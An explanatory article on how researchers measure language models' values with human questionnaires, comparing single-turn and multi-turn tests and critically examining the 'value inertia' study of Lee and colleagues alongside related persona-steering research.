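# Single-turn and multi-turn evaluation of language-model values

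## How a language model is asked about its values

A large language model is a program that continues a given text, one word or part of a word at a time. People ask chat products that run on these models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, about ageing parents, quarrels at work and whom to vote for, and the replies tend to favour some views over others. Researchers usually try to measure this tendency by giving the model a questionnaire that psychologists wrote for people and scoring the answers much as they would score a person's.

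Most of these tests ask each question in a separate conversation, so the model can't see earlier questions or replies. This is single-turn evaluation, where a turn is one message to the model and its reply. In multi-turn evaluation, the reply being evaluated comes after earlier messages that the model can read. Everyday use is often more like a multi-turn test, since people may continue one conversation for dozens of messages.

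Lee, Lee and Cho (2024), in *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, deliberately used a single-turn test. They gave two value questionnaires to seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, and told each model to answer as a series of invented people. The answers varied less from person to person than one would expect, a stability they call value inertia. They argued that in a longer conversation, other things can shift an answer or keep it the same: stored memory, reused context, the ranking of instructions, the model's consistency with what it has already written, and rounds of feedback or argument. A stable answer would then no longer be evidence of a stable model. Judging this argument requires knowing what text a model receives when it answers and what a questionnaire score is.

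### What the model reads

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it continues a text. Chatting with the model does not change them. A company may later train a new version on saved conversations, but that produces a different model. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says it does not train on data from its programming interface unless the customer consents.

Only the input changes from turn to turn. When someone sends a fifth message, the software sends the model the four earlier messages, the four replies and the new message, in order. The model processes the whole transcript and writes a reply, which is added to the transcript for the next turn. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers connecting their software to the Claude models, calls the interface "stateless" because the programmer sends the full history with every request. OpenAI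 describes its own requests in the same way. Both companies also offer to store the conversation on their servers, so that the programmer sends only the new message. The model still needs the earlier text, however, and OpenAI still bills all of it as input at every turn.

The context is all the text that the model reads when it writes a reply. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens it to a "working memory", separate from the model's training data. The context has a limit, currently up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) for Anthropic's models, so what the model reads can differ from what the user sees on the screen. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, explains that ChatGPT shortens conversations that grow too long, favouring the newest and most relevant parts, and that the user may not know which parts are left.

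Many recent models write out their reasoning before they reply, and users do not normally see it in full. The interface keeps this reasoning in the transcript by default for Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models, but removes it for earlier ones. Two models can therefore have the same visible conversation but quite different amounts of their own earlier reasoning in the transcript.

Anything a model seems to remember from an earlier session is also text in its context. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, starts a session by loading up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of notes that the model wrote in previous sessions.

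Each message in the transcript has a role, a label that identifies its source. Three roles are enough for most purposes. The system message contains standing instructions, such as to act as an assistant for a bank's customers. User messages come from the person chatting, and assistant messages are the model's replies. OpenAI uses a finer division, with "system" reserved for OpenAI itself, "developer" for whoever builds the application, and "tool" for the output of other programs. When instructions conflict, the roles determine which one takes precedence, a rule known as the instruction hierarchy.

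A role label does not prove who wrote a message. Anthropic tells programmers that earlier assistant messages need not come from Claude, and OpenAI also lets developers send "assistant" messages that no model produced. Researchers can therefore write the model's half of a conversation themselves and see how the model continues it. OpenAI may also insert its own system messages, and developers may not know that these exist or what they contain, so a tester who has put nothing in the context cannot be sure it is empty.

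### Questionnaires written for people

Two questionnaires are common in this research. The Portrait Values Questionnaire is based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory that values are broad goals, such as independence, safety or power, that people rank differently. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which Jesse Graham and colleagues developed, covers five moral concerns: harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority and purity.

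Each item of the Portrait Values Questionnaire describes a person in one sentence, and the respondent rates how similar they are to that person. For example, one item describes a woman (or a man, in the male version) who considers it important to form her views independently. Ratings run from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"), and the rating for this item counts toward the score for the value that Schwartz calls self-direction of thought. The revised edition has 57 items, three for each of 19 values. An older edition with 40 items and ten values is also in use.

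In one of their prompts for the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, Lee and colleagues ask the respondent to rate how relevant "whether or not someone suffered emotionally" is to deciding whether something is right or wrong. The six possible answers range from "not at all relevant" to "extremely relevant". Other items are statements, such as that hurting a defenceless animal is among the worst things a person can do. For that item, Lee and colleagues list "like me" answers, so a rating of 5 means "very relevant" on one item and "mostly like me" on another.

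Raw ratings have a well-known weakness, which is that some respondents give high marks to everything. Researchers who use the Portrait Values Questionnaire correct for this by centring the scores. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, did it as follows:

centred score of a value = average of its three ratings − average of all 57 ratings

Suppose one respondent averages 5 over the whole questionnaire, with 6 on the items about caring for people close to her and 4 on those about dominating others. A second averages 3, with 4 on caring and 2 on dominance. Subtracting each respondent's average gives both +1 for caring and −1 for dominance, so they have the same priorities and differ only in how high their ratings are overall. In the data from 53,472 people that Rozen and colleagues used as their human benchmark, caring scored highest of the 19 values, at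 +0.79, and dominance lowest, at −1.40.

Because of centring, a model's score for one value can change during a conversation when only its ratings for other values have changed. The 19 centred scores of a completed questionnaire always add up to zero. If a long conversation leads a model to rate the three items on personal security two points higher, the average of all 57 ratings rises by about 0.1, and the centred score for every other value falls by that amount. The fall is small here, but it grows as more ratings change. If a model's score for tradition, say, drops after a conversation, the raw ratings are needed to tell whether the model rated tradition lower.

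In Schwartz's theory, values also form a circle in which neighbours are compatible and opposites conflict. Self-direction is next to stimulation (the wish for novelty), and both are opposite conformity. More broadly, openness to change is opposite conservation, and self-transcendence (concern for others) is opposite self-enhancement. Human data support the circle well. When researchers plot the 19 values so that those with strongly correlated scores are close together, the points form a rough ring in the predicted order.

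This lets testers check whether a set of answers is coherent, which they cannot do with a single item. Rozen and colleagues ran this check on GPT-4, Gemini Pro, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two of Gemma 2. They put all 57 items into one prompt, repeated this 300 times for each kind of prompt, and measured how far the resulting plot lay from the human one, with 0 for a perfect match. Given only the questionnaire's instructions, and at the setting that minimises random variation, GPT-4 scored 0.92 and Gemini Pro 0.87, which is a poor fit. The researchers then added a phrase telling the model to answer as a person with a particular priority, such as obeying all rules and laws, and changed the priority from run to run. The distances fell to 0.23 for GPT-4 and 0.11 for Gemini Pro. The phrase raised the scores of the value it named and that value's neighbours, and lowered the scores of values on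 the far side of the circle.

Rozen and colleagues conclude that a model without such a phrase cannot count as an individual with a coherent set of priorities. That may be a little strong, because correlations need variation, and a model that gives nearly the same answers 300 times provides hardly any. A poor fit to the circle can therefore come from answers that barely vary as well as from answers that contradict each other, and the researchers report both. The experiment does establish that, for models of 2024, a few words of context can rearrange a whole profile of values in an orderly way.

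Value questionnaires designed for people rest on the assumption that a person's values stay the same across unrelated contexts. Her ranking of security and independence, for example, should not depend on whether she has just been chatting about chess. In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers carry this assumption over when they use the questionnaires on language models. From tests of 21 models, including GPT-3.5 and members of the Llama 2 and Mistral families, they argue that it does not hold for many of them.

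### The same question, fresh and in mid-conversation

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, have a compact notation for the comparison. Let x be a question, y an answer, and c the conversation or reading that came before. Then

- p(y | x, ∅) is the probability of answer y when the tester asks x fresh;
- p(y | x, c) is the probability of answer y when the tester asks x after c.

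The vertical bar means "given", and ∅ is the empty set. The notation uses probabilities because a model usually has no single answer to a question. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word and the software draws one, so the same question in the same context may get a 4 one time and a 5 the next.

For example, the item about a woman to whom it is important never to annoy anyone measures a form of conformity. In one conversation, a tester gives the model a one-line system message ("You are a helpful assistant") and immediately asks it to rate the item. In another, with the same system message, a user first spends four turns on a neighbour who plays the drums at midnight. The model suggests a friendly note, then a firmer one, then a formal complaint, then a letter to the landlord. The tester then asks for the rating. In this second conversation, the system message is the first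 message, the item is the tenth, and c is the eight messages between them. In the first conversation, c is the empty set because there is no earlier conversation, although there is still a system message. The tester repeats each version 100 times. The numbers below are made up for illustration.

| Rating | Asked fresh | Asked as the tenth message |
|---|---|---|
| 1, not like me at all | 0 | 5 |
| 2, not like me | 5 | 25 |
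| 3, a little like me | 20 | 40 |
| 4, somewhat like me | 50 | 20 |
| 5, like me | 20 | 10 |
| 6, very much like me | 5 | 0 |
| Average | 4.00 | 3.05 |

The left column estimates p(y | x, ∅) and the right column estimates p(y | x, c). The two clearly differ here, but it took many runs to show it. Under the left-hand distribution, two fresh answers to the same item would disagree about two times in three, so a mismatch between one early answer and one late answer is no evidence that the conversation had an effect. Averages, on the other hand, can hide a real difference. A model that answered 2 in half of the runs and 6 in the other half would average 4.00, the same as the model in the left column, but would behave quite differently.

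Here, "values" means only patterns in a model's answers and choices. Lee and colleagues define value inertia by the stability of such patterns. Geng and colleagues note that a stated belief need not match whatever goes on inside the model, just as people shade their answers to look good. They also record how a model acts, for instance whether it picks a vegan restaurant as well as speaking up for veganism. This adds evidence, but still only about behaviour. If a model rates independence at 6 in every run, we can conclude that it reliably gives that rating, but we can't infer an inner conviction from it.

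Even when limited in this way, the comparison does not show why p(y | x, ∅) and p(y | x, c) differ or agree. In the example, the ratings may have been lowered by the user's annoyance, the stern letters that the model wrote and then read back, the subject of noisy neighbours, or the length of the transcript. Matching columns would also need explaining, because a model can repeat an answer when its training strongly favours it or when its own earlier answer is in the transcript for it to copy.

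## What single-turn tests have found: value inertia

Lee and colleagues define value inertia as the "empirical stability of decision-making patterns across prompting contexts". The contexts here are the invented people the model plays. A model shows value inertia on fairness if it rates fairness as very important both when it plays a Romanian factory worker and when it plays a Kenyan sales manager.

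Other researchers use "inertia" for tendencies that appear within one conversation. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) uses "contextual inertia" for a model's tendency to stick to its earlier reasoning when it receives new instructions, even if part of that reasoning no longer holds. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) uses "inertia" for a model's tendency to repeat the verdict it gave earlier in a debate, called "verdict inertia" here to distinguish it from the other kinds. Both depend on an earlier reply that the model can read, so neither can arise in a single-turn test.

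### The experiment

Between April and June 2024, Lee and colleagues questioned seven models: Claude 3 Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the 70B and 8B versions of Llama 3. They published the work in July 2026 in the proceedings of ACL, a computational linguistics conference, so the findings are about models that were at least two years old by then.

Every prompt contained a persona, one questionnaire item, six lettered answer options and an instruction to pick one. The researchers built each persona by drawing eleven attributes at random, including age, income, religion, occupation and country. Every religion was equally likely to be drawn, regardless of how many people follow it, and the attributes did not have to be consistent with each other. One persona is a 33-year-old divorced Muslim man, born in Macao and living in Italy, who runs a farm, has the highest possible income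 and has no schooling beyond early childhood education. The personas included no moral or political opinions.

The models answered the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and the Portrait Values Questionnaire for three sets of 200 personas, although the results for Claude 3 Opus on the moral questionnaire cover only two sets. Models often wrote several sentences instead of a letter, so Claude 3 Haiku extracted the chosen option from each reply. One of the researchers checked 89 replies given without a persona and found that Haiku had extracted the correct option for about 95% of the value items and all of the moral items.

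On average, about 60% of answers fell on a single option, and in some cases over 95% did. When asked whether hurting a defenceless animal is among the worst things a person can do, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o agreed strongly in over 90% of their answers. Only about half of the answers agreed that all children need to learn respect for authority.

### Two measures of stability

Lee and colleagues summarise this concentration with an Inertia Index. For a moral concern d, let p be the shares of answers that fall on each of the six options. Then

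I(d) = 1 − H(p) / log₂ 6

H(p) is the Shannon entropy, which measures how spread out the answers are. It is the sum of each option's share of the answers multiplied by log₂(1/share). If the answers are evenly spread over the six options, H(p) is log₂ 6, or about 2.58, and the index is 0. If all the answers are the same, H(p) is 0 and the index is 1.

Suppose 70% of answers fall on one option, 25% on another and 5% on a third. Then

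H(p) = 0.70 × 0.51 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.05 × 4.32 ≈ 1.08

I(d) = 1 − 1.08 / 2.58 ≈ 0.58

The index would be 0.58 whether the three options were neighbours on the scale or included both ends, so the researchers also report the share of answers on the top two options.

Their measure of steerability, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, compares the answers with and without personas. Let q be the shares without a persona, and m the average of p and q. Then

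divergence = H(m) − ½ H(p) − ½ H(q)

The divergence is 0 if the two sets of shares are identical and 1 if they have no option in common. In the same example, suppose the model always gives the same answer without a persona. The divergence is about 0.17 if that answer is the option that got 70% under personas, and about 0.55 if it is the option that got 25%.

Averaged over the seven models, the results for the moral questionnaire, which calls loyalty "Ingroup", were as follows.

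| Moral concern | Inertia Index | Divergence from no persona | Answers on top two options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.50 | 0.29 | 91% |
| Harm | 0.46 | 0.29 | 89% |
| Loyalty | 0.20 | 0.47 | 68% |
| Authority | 0.19 | 0.48 | 66% |
| Purity | 0.17 | 0.43 | 62% |

In all seven models, Harm and Fairness had a higher Inertia Index than the other three concerns. The divergences follow the same division in only three of the six models for which Lee and colleagues list them, although they state that it holds in every model. Claude 3 Sonnet, for instance, had a higher divergence on Fairness (0.347) than on Loyalty (0.225).

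A model can also be both concentrated and steerable. On Harm, GPT-4o had the second-highest Inertia Index of the seven models (0.59), but its divergence was 0.46, as high as on Purity. Asking GPT-4o to play a person changed its answers a lot, but which person it played mattered much less.

Another weakness of the index is that it pools the six items belonging to each concern. A model that ignored personas and always answered 5 on three items and 2 on the other three would have an index of about 0.61. If it still ignored personas but gave all six items different ratings, its index would be 0. Some of the low values for Loyalty, Authority and Purity could therefore come from differences between items rather than from responses to the persona.

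To find out which attributes matter, the researchers used answers to the Portrait Values Questionnaire from Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Command-R+, a model outside the main seven. They report Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. Religion had a large effect on Tradition (d = 1.42), with average ratings of 2.48 for non-religious personas and 4.32 for Orthodox ones. Its effect on Universalism, the value closest to harm and fairness, was 0.32, and no effect of sex was above 0.17.

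Each figure is the largest gap between any two groups. Eight religious categories give 28 pairs to choose from, which pushes the largest gap up, while sex gives only one pair. This can hardly explain a d of 1.42, but it could explain part of the 0.32. One of the items on tradition also mentions following "the customs of a religion", so a persona's religion nearly determines the answer. Lee and colleagues warn that the effect may be partly a stereotype.

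### What the robustness checks establish

The researchers compared results across the three sets of personas to show that they did not depend on a particular set. The correlations between sets were about 0.99 for every model, so the researchers conclude that the bias lies in the models. But all three sets came from the same random procedure, and averages over 200 draws from the same source will nearly always agree.

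Real people would pass this check too. Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, report results for 1,282 Norwegians who completed a version of the moral questionnaire. On a scale from 6 to 36, the averages for the five concerns range from 20.0 to 27.0, and individuals typically differ from them by 4 or 5 points. An average over 200 people has an error of about 0.3 points (5/√200 ≈ 0.35), so the profiles of two random samples of 200 Norwegians would correlate at about 0.99, even though the people in them disagree with each other. A correlation this high shows that the researchers measured the average precisely, not that personas fail to move the model.

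The same goes for their finding that the scores vary less as the number of personas grows, since any average varies less when it includes more samples. Their finding that Harm and Fairness varied less to begin with is more informative.

Comparing answers with and without personas tests the claim more directly. Models ranked the values in a similar order in both conditions, with rank correlations from 0.90 to 0.98, so the typical persona did not overturn a model's priorities. But these are averages, and personas that push a model in opposite directions cancel out. Lee and colleagues present the result as evidence that forcing the model to choose a letter did not create the consistency. The comparison can't establish that, because both conditions used the same answer format.

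The check on question order is hard to interpret. The stated worry was that the models might favour an answer because of its position in the list of options, but the researchers shuffled the order of the questionnaire items instead, using 60 personas. In the main experiment every item had its own prompt, so the order of the items could not have influenced the model. Yet when they shuffled the items, the centred score for Harm fell from +0.60 to +0.14, and the score for Fairness rose from −0.29 to +0.04. Averages over 60 personas should not shift that far by chance. Perhaps this check put several items into one prompt, in which case it did not test isolated questions.

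They report a correlation of 0.77 between the two orders. The five pairs of scores they publish give a correlation of only about 0.49, though they may have used ratings of individual items. The scores for the original order also conflict with the main experiment. Fairness is below average and Purity above average in this check, but the main experiment found the opposite for every model. These discrepancies make the check weak evidence.

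Reversing the answer scale would have been a better test, and Andersen and Dichas did this with newer models. They asked each item in a fresh conversation, once with 1 as the low end of the scale and once with 1 as the high end. The reversal roughly halved the squared distance between the model's profile and the Norwegian average, from 5.42 to 2.80 for the 4B version of Gemma 4 and from 8.98 to 4.42 for Qwen3-14B. The smaller Qwen3-8B had a 99% chance of passing two attention-check items in the usual order but only about 30% in the reversed order, which suggests that it was responding to the digits more than to their meaning. These are single runs on a few small models, but they show that a score can depend heavily on the answer format even without earlier conversation.

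### Newer models and better personas

*Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) describes a similar single-turn test of 15 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4 and Llama 4 Maverick. The researchers used 100 personas and put each moral item to each persona ten times. This repetition let them separate the effect of a persona from chance variation. Lee and colleagues could not do so because they collected only one answer per persona and item.

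Costa and colleagues averaged the ten ratings for each persona and item. For each item, they calculated the standard deviation of these averages across personas, then averaged the standard deviations over all items. The result, which they call moral susceptibility, is a measure of how much ratings vary between personas that differences between items can't distort. On a scale from 0 to 5, it ranged from 0.66 for GPT-4o Mini to 1.04 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

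Across the 15 models, repeatability and susceptibility to personas were practically uncorrelated (−0.03). Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, gave almost exactly the same rating every time it played the same persona, with a standard deviation of about 0.01. Between personas, its ratings had a standard deviation of 0.75, close to that of most other models. A tester who asked it the same question many times under one persona could easily mistake it for a model that personas don't affect.

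The main finding of Lee and colleagues also holds in these models. In 13 of the 15, ratings for both Harm and Fairness varied less between personas than ratings for any other concern. The exceptions, GPT-4.1 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, are both small models. One persona is a single line describing a traditionalist who firmly believes that people should celebrate Christmas only in December. Compared with no persona, it raised the average rating for Purity from 1.95 to 4.40 and for Authority from 2.55 to 4.58, while Harm hardly changed, from 4.11 to 4.20. However, Harm fell to 2.91 with another persona, a sceptical statistician.

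How far a model moves also depends on what the persona is about. Andersen and Dichas wrote one persona who cares most about preventing suffering and treating everyone fairly, and another who puts loyalty, institutions and tradition first. They added the rise in the average score for loyalty, authority and purity under the traditional persona to the rise in the average score for care and fairness under the other. The total was 32.6 out of a possible 60 points for Gemma 4 and 21.9 for Qwen3-14B. Models' answers to the Portrait Values Questionnaire also shifted when Rozen and colleagues told them which priority to adopt.

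*Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B, and found that political ideology produced the clearest differences in moral profile. Conservative personas put more weight on loyalty, authority and purity, and liberal ones on care and fairness. Several effects of age, social class and country were not statistically significant. Lee and colleagues included age, income and country in their personas but not politics, the attribute that seems to matter most. Their experiment therefore establishes inertia only for short demographic descriptions, and they acknowledge that longer backstories or dialogues might have a stronger effect.

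Some apparent inertia is only a failure to engage with the questions. Three of the six models that Andersen and Dichas tested failed the attention check. Two of them, NorMistral-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, gave such flat answers that changing the persona moved the total by less than 2 points. On average they looked quite close to the Norwegians, because flat answers near the middle of the scale are never far from anybody's average. Flat answers can't explain the results of Lee and colleagues, whose models clearly distinguished one item from another, but they are a reason to include attention checks in such tests.

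### Would people agree as much?

Stable answers are surprising only if real people with these backgrounds would answer differently. Most people think that cruelty is wrong, whatever their age, job or religion. Lee and colleagues found that power came last among the ten values in six of the seven models they tested. Dominance also came last in the large human sample used by Rozen and colleagues, so a model that gave every persona a low score for power might be representing people accurately.

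The Norwegian survey allows a rough comparison for the moral concerns. Andersen and Dichas report how much people differ on the sum of the six items for each concern, and also Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer the six. If the items are all equally spread, these two figures determine the spread of a single item. For Harm, the sum has a standard deviation of 4.2 and alpha is 0.62. This implies an average correlation of 0.21 between items, and solving

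4.2² = 6 × s² × (1 + 5 × 0.21)

gives a standard deviation s of about 1.2 for a single item. In the table below, the last column averages the figures that Costa and colleagues report for their 15 models.

| Moral concern | Norwegians: average rating (1–6) | Norwegians: spread on one item | Models: spread between personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 4.5 | 1.2 | 0.63 |
| Fairness | 4.5 | 1.1 | 0.55 |
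| Loyalty | 3.6 | 1.2 | 0.89 |
| Authority | 3.7 | 1.2 | 0.86 |
| Purity | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.98 |

The Norwegians also rate harm and fairness highest, and they disagree slightly less about fairness than about the rest. This difference is much larger in the models, whose spread is about three quarters of the human spread on loyalty, authority and purity but only about half on harm and fairness. Human agreement therefore explains some of the pattern, but probably not all of it. The comparison is imperfect because the human figures include some careless answers, which the ten repetitions average out for the models, and because the human sample comes from one country while the personas come from all over the world. The models also start closer to the top of the scale on harm and fairness, so they have less room to move up.

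Another reason to expect modest variation is that sex, age and education explain rather little of the large differences between individuals. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, compared seven open models from the Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS families with data from the European Social Survey. They told the models to answer the Portrait Values Questionnaire as, for example, a young person or someone on the political right. The answers mostly moved in the same direction as the real differences between such groups (in 62 of 80 comparisons with the 40-item edition). But relative to the spread of the ten values in a profile, the models' answers moved by about 0.7, while the human groups differed by only 0.2.

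By this standard the models moved too much. The two comparisons are compatible. A persona that gives only someone's age and education leaves most of their values open, and a model that assigns typical values to each persona will show less variety than real people do, even if it exaggerates the differences between groups. Lee and colleagues expected diverse personas to bring out a wide range of opinions, but with purely demographic personas, even an accurate model would produce a much narrower range than real individuals do.

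The comparison with people also raises a doubt about what the ratings mean. Song and colleagues measured how likely the same models were to answer real requests for help or advice with replies that human raters had already linked to particular values. Under the demographic personas, these likelihoods shifted too, but they matched the human differences in just 40 of 80 comparisons, as expected by chance. The models could usually recognise which value a questionnaire item was about, but could hardly ever do so for the everyday replies. A model might therefore give a steady answer to an item about fairness because it recognises the topic and knows which answer people approve of. That steadiness would tell us little about the advice the model gives.

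### When inertia is wanted

Lee and colleagues do not regard value inertia as a defect in itself. They think a model should keep its aversion to harm and its preference for fair treatment whichever persona it adopts, and that its developers probably intended this. They argue that if a persona's sex or income changed how much weight the model gave to harm, that would be closer to discrimination than to representation.

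They are more critical of inertia on tradition, authority, conformity and loyalty. People around the world differ on these values, so a model that gives everyone similar answers represents some of them badly. They suggest that a model should change its answers in response to an attribute only when that attribute is associated with the value in human populations, as religion is with tradition. Applying this standard requires knowing how human groups differ, which their experiment did not measure. Song and colleagues compared models with human groups on Schwartz's values and found that the models tended to overshoot the human differences.

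The researchers suspect that inertia on harm and fairness comes from training on human preferences and from Western views common in the training text. Costa and colleagues found that susceptibility to personas varied little between companies' models, and take this as a sign that it comes mainly from initial training on large amounts of text. Neither experiment compared the same model before and after later training, and companies that train their models in similar ways could also get similar results. Song and colleagues did make this comparison, with four pairs of models. Training the models to follow instructions raised their questionnaire scores for socially approved values and traits in 11 of 12 cases. This supports the idea that later training shifts a model's default answers, but doesn't show that the training makes those answers harder to change.

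How hard a model's values are to change also depends on who is trying to change them. Lee and colleagues tested only ordinary personas, not prompts designed to break a model's safeguards, so their low steerability scores on harm don't measure how the models would respond to a determined attack.

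## Does a single turn isolate the model's own values?

Lee and colleagues left conversation out of their experiment on purpose. Its mechanisms, they wrote, would make it hard to tell whether value inertia was responsible for an answer. Spelled out, the argument is roughly this:

1. Value inertia belongs to the model.
2. A fresh prompt contains no earlier reply, no stored memory and no opponent.
3. So if answers stay the same across many different fresh prompts, the cause lies in the model.
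4. A conversation adds mechanisms that can change answers or hold them in place.
5. So without further controls, nobody can credit stability or change in a conversation to value inertia.

Few researchers would dispute that conversation adds such mechanisms, so controls are needed. But the first three steps, which Lee and colleagues rely on to conclude that the bias lies in the models, are each only partly true.

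### Values without a context

A model's weights determine how likely each answer is in any context. Even a fresh prompt provides context, because it contains a question, some instructions and a scale. "The model's own values" must therefore mean either its answers in one context that we treat as the default, or a pattern that holds across many contexts.

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, discuss a more radical view, on which a language model is a mixture of many possible characters and the prompt selects among them. On that view it makes no sense to ask which values the model has. They think the view best describes models that have not yet been trained to follow human preferences, since that training gives a model default positions that a test can look for. The ten models they tested seemed to fall somewhere in between. A model gave the same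 opinion on some political statements however they asked, but its answers on others looked more like draws from a wide range of opinions.

A property can belong to a thing even if it only shows under certain conditions. Sugar is soluble even in a dry bowl, and it can likewise be a fact about a model that it rates fairness highly whichever persona it plays. But a claim about a model's values should specify the contexts it covers, just as a claim about solubility specifies a liquid. Lee and colleagues define value inertia as stability "across prompting contexts", and a conversation is one of those contexts. By that definition, a model whose answers stay the same across 200 personas but change after ten turns of chat has less value inertia than one whose answers stay the same in both cases. Leaving out conversation therefore removes possible distortions but also narrows the range of contexts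 in which they tested stability.

### What a fresh prompt already contains

The persona prompt tells the model to role-play and think from the person's perspective, so every answer depends partly on how well the model follows that instruction. A model that is bad at role-play will seem to have firm values. Instructions conflict with a model's defaults even in a single turn, although Lee and colleagues list the instruction hierarchy among the complications of conversation. *AuAu* (2026), a test of authoritarian attitudes, includes a condition with an authoritarian system message. In one version of the test, this message changed most models' answers from disagreement to agreement, and the answers of Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 shifted most.

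A model can also influence itself within one turn. If it writes out its reasoning first, the final answer follows text that it has just produced. For a question x, an answer y and a piece of reasoning r,

p(y | x) = Σ p(r | x) × p(y | x, r)

where the sum runs over everything the model might write before answering. This applies even to the older models that Lee and colleagues tested, which often wrote several sentences. Whenever the letter came last, the model had already read its own case for it.

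*MoReBench* (2025) replaced the reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-R1 and a 30B Qwen model with arguments by human experts in 30 moral cases. Arguments against a model's original choice could change its final choice. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) tested OLMo-3-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in scenarios where they tended to act against their own stated moral judgment. Asking the models to think about what was at stake before acting moved their actions closer to that judgment, more than a non-moral writing task of the same length did. For OLMo-3, a single sentence naming the moral norm, with no reasoning, had about a third of the effect.

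It is less clear how much reasoning changes answers to ordinary value questions. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that step-by-step reasoning shifted the value profile of every model tested, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen3-8B-Base, and that overall it favoured conservation and self-enhancement. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compares five models, including GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5, with and without their "thinking" mode. The share of answers that named a given ethical framework as their basis shifted by at most five percentage points, which is within the uncertainty of an experiment with three runs. But changes in opposite directions cancel out in these shares, and a model's verdict can change even when the named framework doesn't, so the small shifts are weak evidence that reasoning makes no difference.

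Defenders of single-turn tests can reply that the model wrote the reasoning, so the reasoning's influence is part of what the model contributes. That seems right to me, but the same argument applies to the model's earlier replies in a conversation, which it also wrote.

If the user's messages are fixed in advance, the formula above still applies, with the model's earlier replies in place of its reasoning. The model wrote both, so counting turns is a poor way to separate its contribution from outside influence.

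A single turn can also contain many questions. Rozen and colleagues put all 57 items of the Portrait Values Questionnaire into one prompt, which lets items influence each other. Andersen and Dichas also tried giving their models the whole moral questionnaire at once. Only Gemma 4 produced usable answers in both scale directions (27 of 32 items in one and 19 in the other), and the three Qwen models produced none. Asking each item separately avoids this, but Andersen and Dichas point out that separate answers contain no information about how a model's answer to one item relates to its answer to another. They therefore could not test whether care and fairness are correlated in models as they are in Norwegians.

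### What the varied prompts have in common

Lee and colleagues changed the persona from one prompt to the next but did not change the invitation to role-play, the instruction to always point to a letter, the wording of the items, the order of the six options or the default settings of each company's interface. If an answer stays the same when only the persona changes, any of these constants may have helped to keep it the same.

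Forcing a model to choose an option can produce an answer that it would not normally give. In January 2024, Röttger and colleagues gave ten models the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 political statements, four degrees of agreement and no neutral option. When they listed the options without insisting on a choice, three of the four GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions never picked one. Even the most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, failed to pick one about a quarter of the time. The researchers read 100 of these replies and found that the model stressed that it could not express an opinion in 95 and argued for both sides in 63.

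They then varied the wording for Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when they asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when they asked for its "view". It contradicted itself in this way on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral did so on 14. Finally, they asked both models to take a clear stance in free text, such as a blog post. GPT-3.5 reversed its majority answer on 19 statements and Mistral on 23, and every reversal went from agreement to disagreement.

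This one-sided pattern suggests that the answer format was partly responsible. Multiple choice may have encouraged the models to agree, a tendency called acquiescence, which *Framing the Narrative* (2026) gives as a reason to also collect free-text answers. Or the writing task may have encouraged them to disagree, as they did in 79% of the 200 texts that the researchers checked by hand. Either way, a model that agrees with an item under every persona may be responding to the format as much as to the item.

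Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They treat consistency as necessary for having a value. They used 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics to compare answers to paraphrases, to related questions, to translations into four languages, and to multiple-choice and open versions of the same question. The models included GPT-4o and versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Yi and Command R. Their measure of inconsistency is 0 if the answers do not change and about 0.46 if they flip completely between support and opposition. Across related questions on one topic, Llama 3 70B was more consistent than a group of 84 people, with an average of 0.19 compared with 0.29.

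The comparison with people favors the model because the two were scored differently. People gave one answer per question, so every change of answer counted in full. The model was scored on the probabilities it gave the options, so a move from 60% support to 40% adds very little to its inconsistency score. A model that gave every option equal probability on every question would appear perfectly consistent. This could also help explain why Llama 3 scored better, at 0.12, before it was trained to follow instructions.

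The two sets of results are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Moore and colleagues report consistency mainly in models with at least 34 billion parameters, and Mistral 7B is much smaller. Their averages also hide large differences between topics. Llama 3 scored 0 on women's rights but about 0.4 on euthanasia, close to the maximum. Röttger and colleagues likewise found that contradictions clustered on certain statements. Both of their models stayed in the same quarter of the political map under every wording, even though a change of wording could move GPT-3.5 further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test. A model's general leaning therefore seems to change less with rewording than its answers on contested questions do. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that inertia is strongest on harm and fairness, where people tend to agree.

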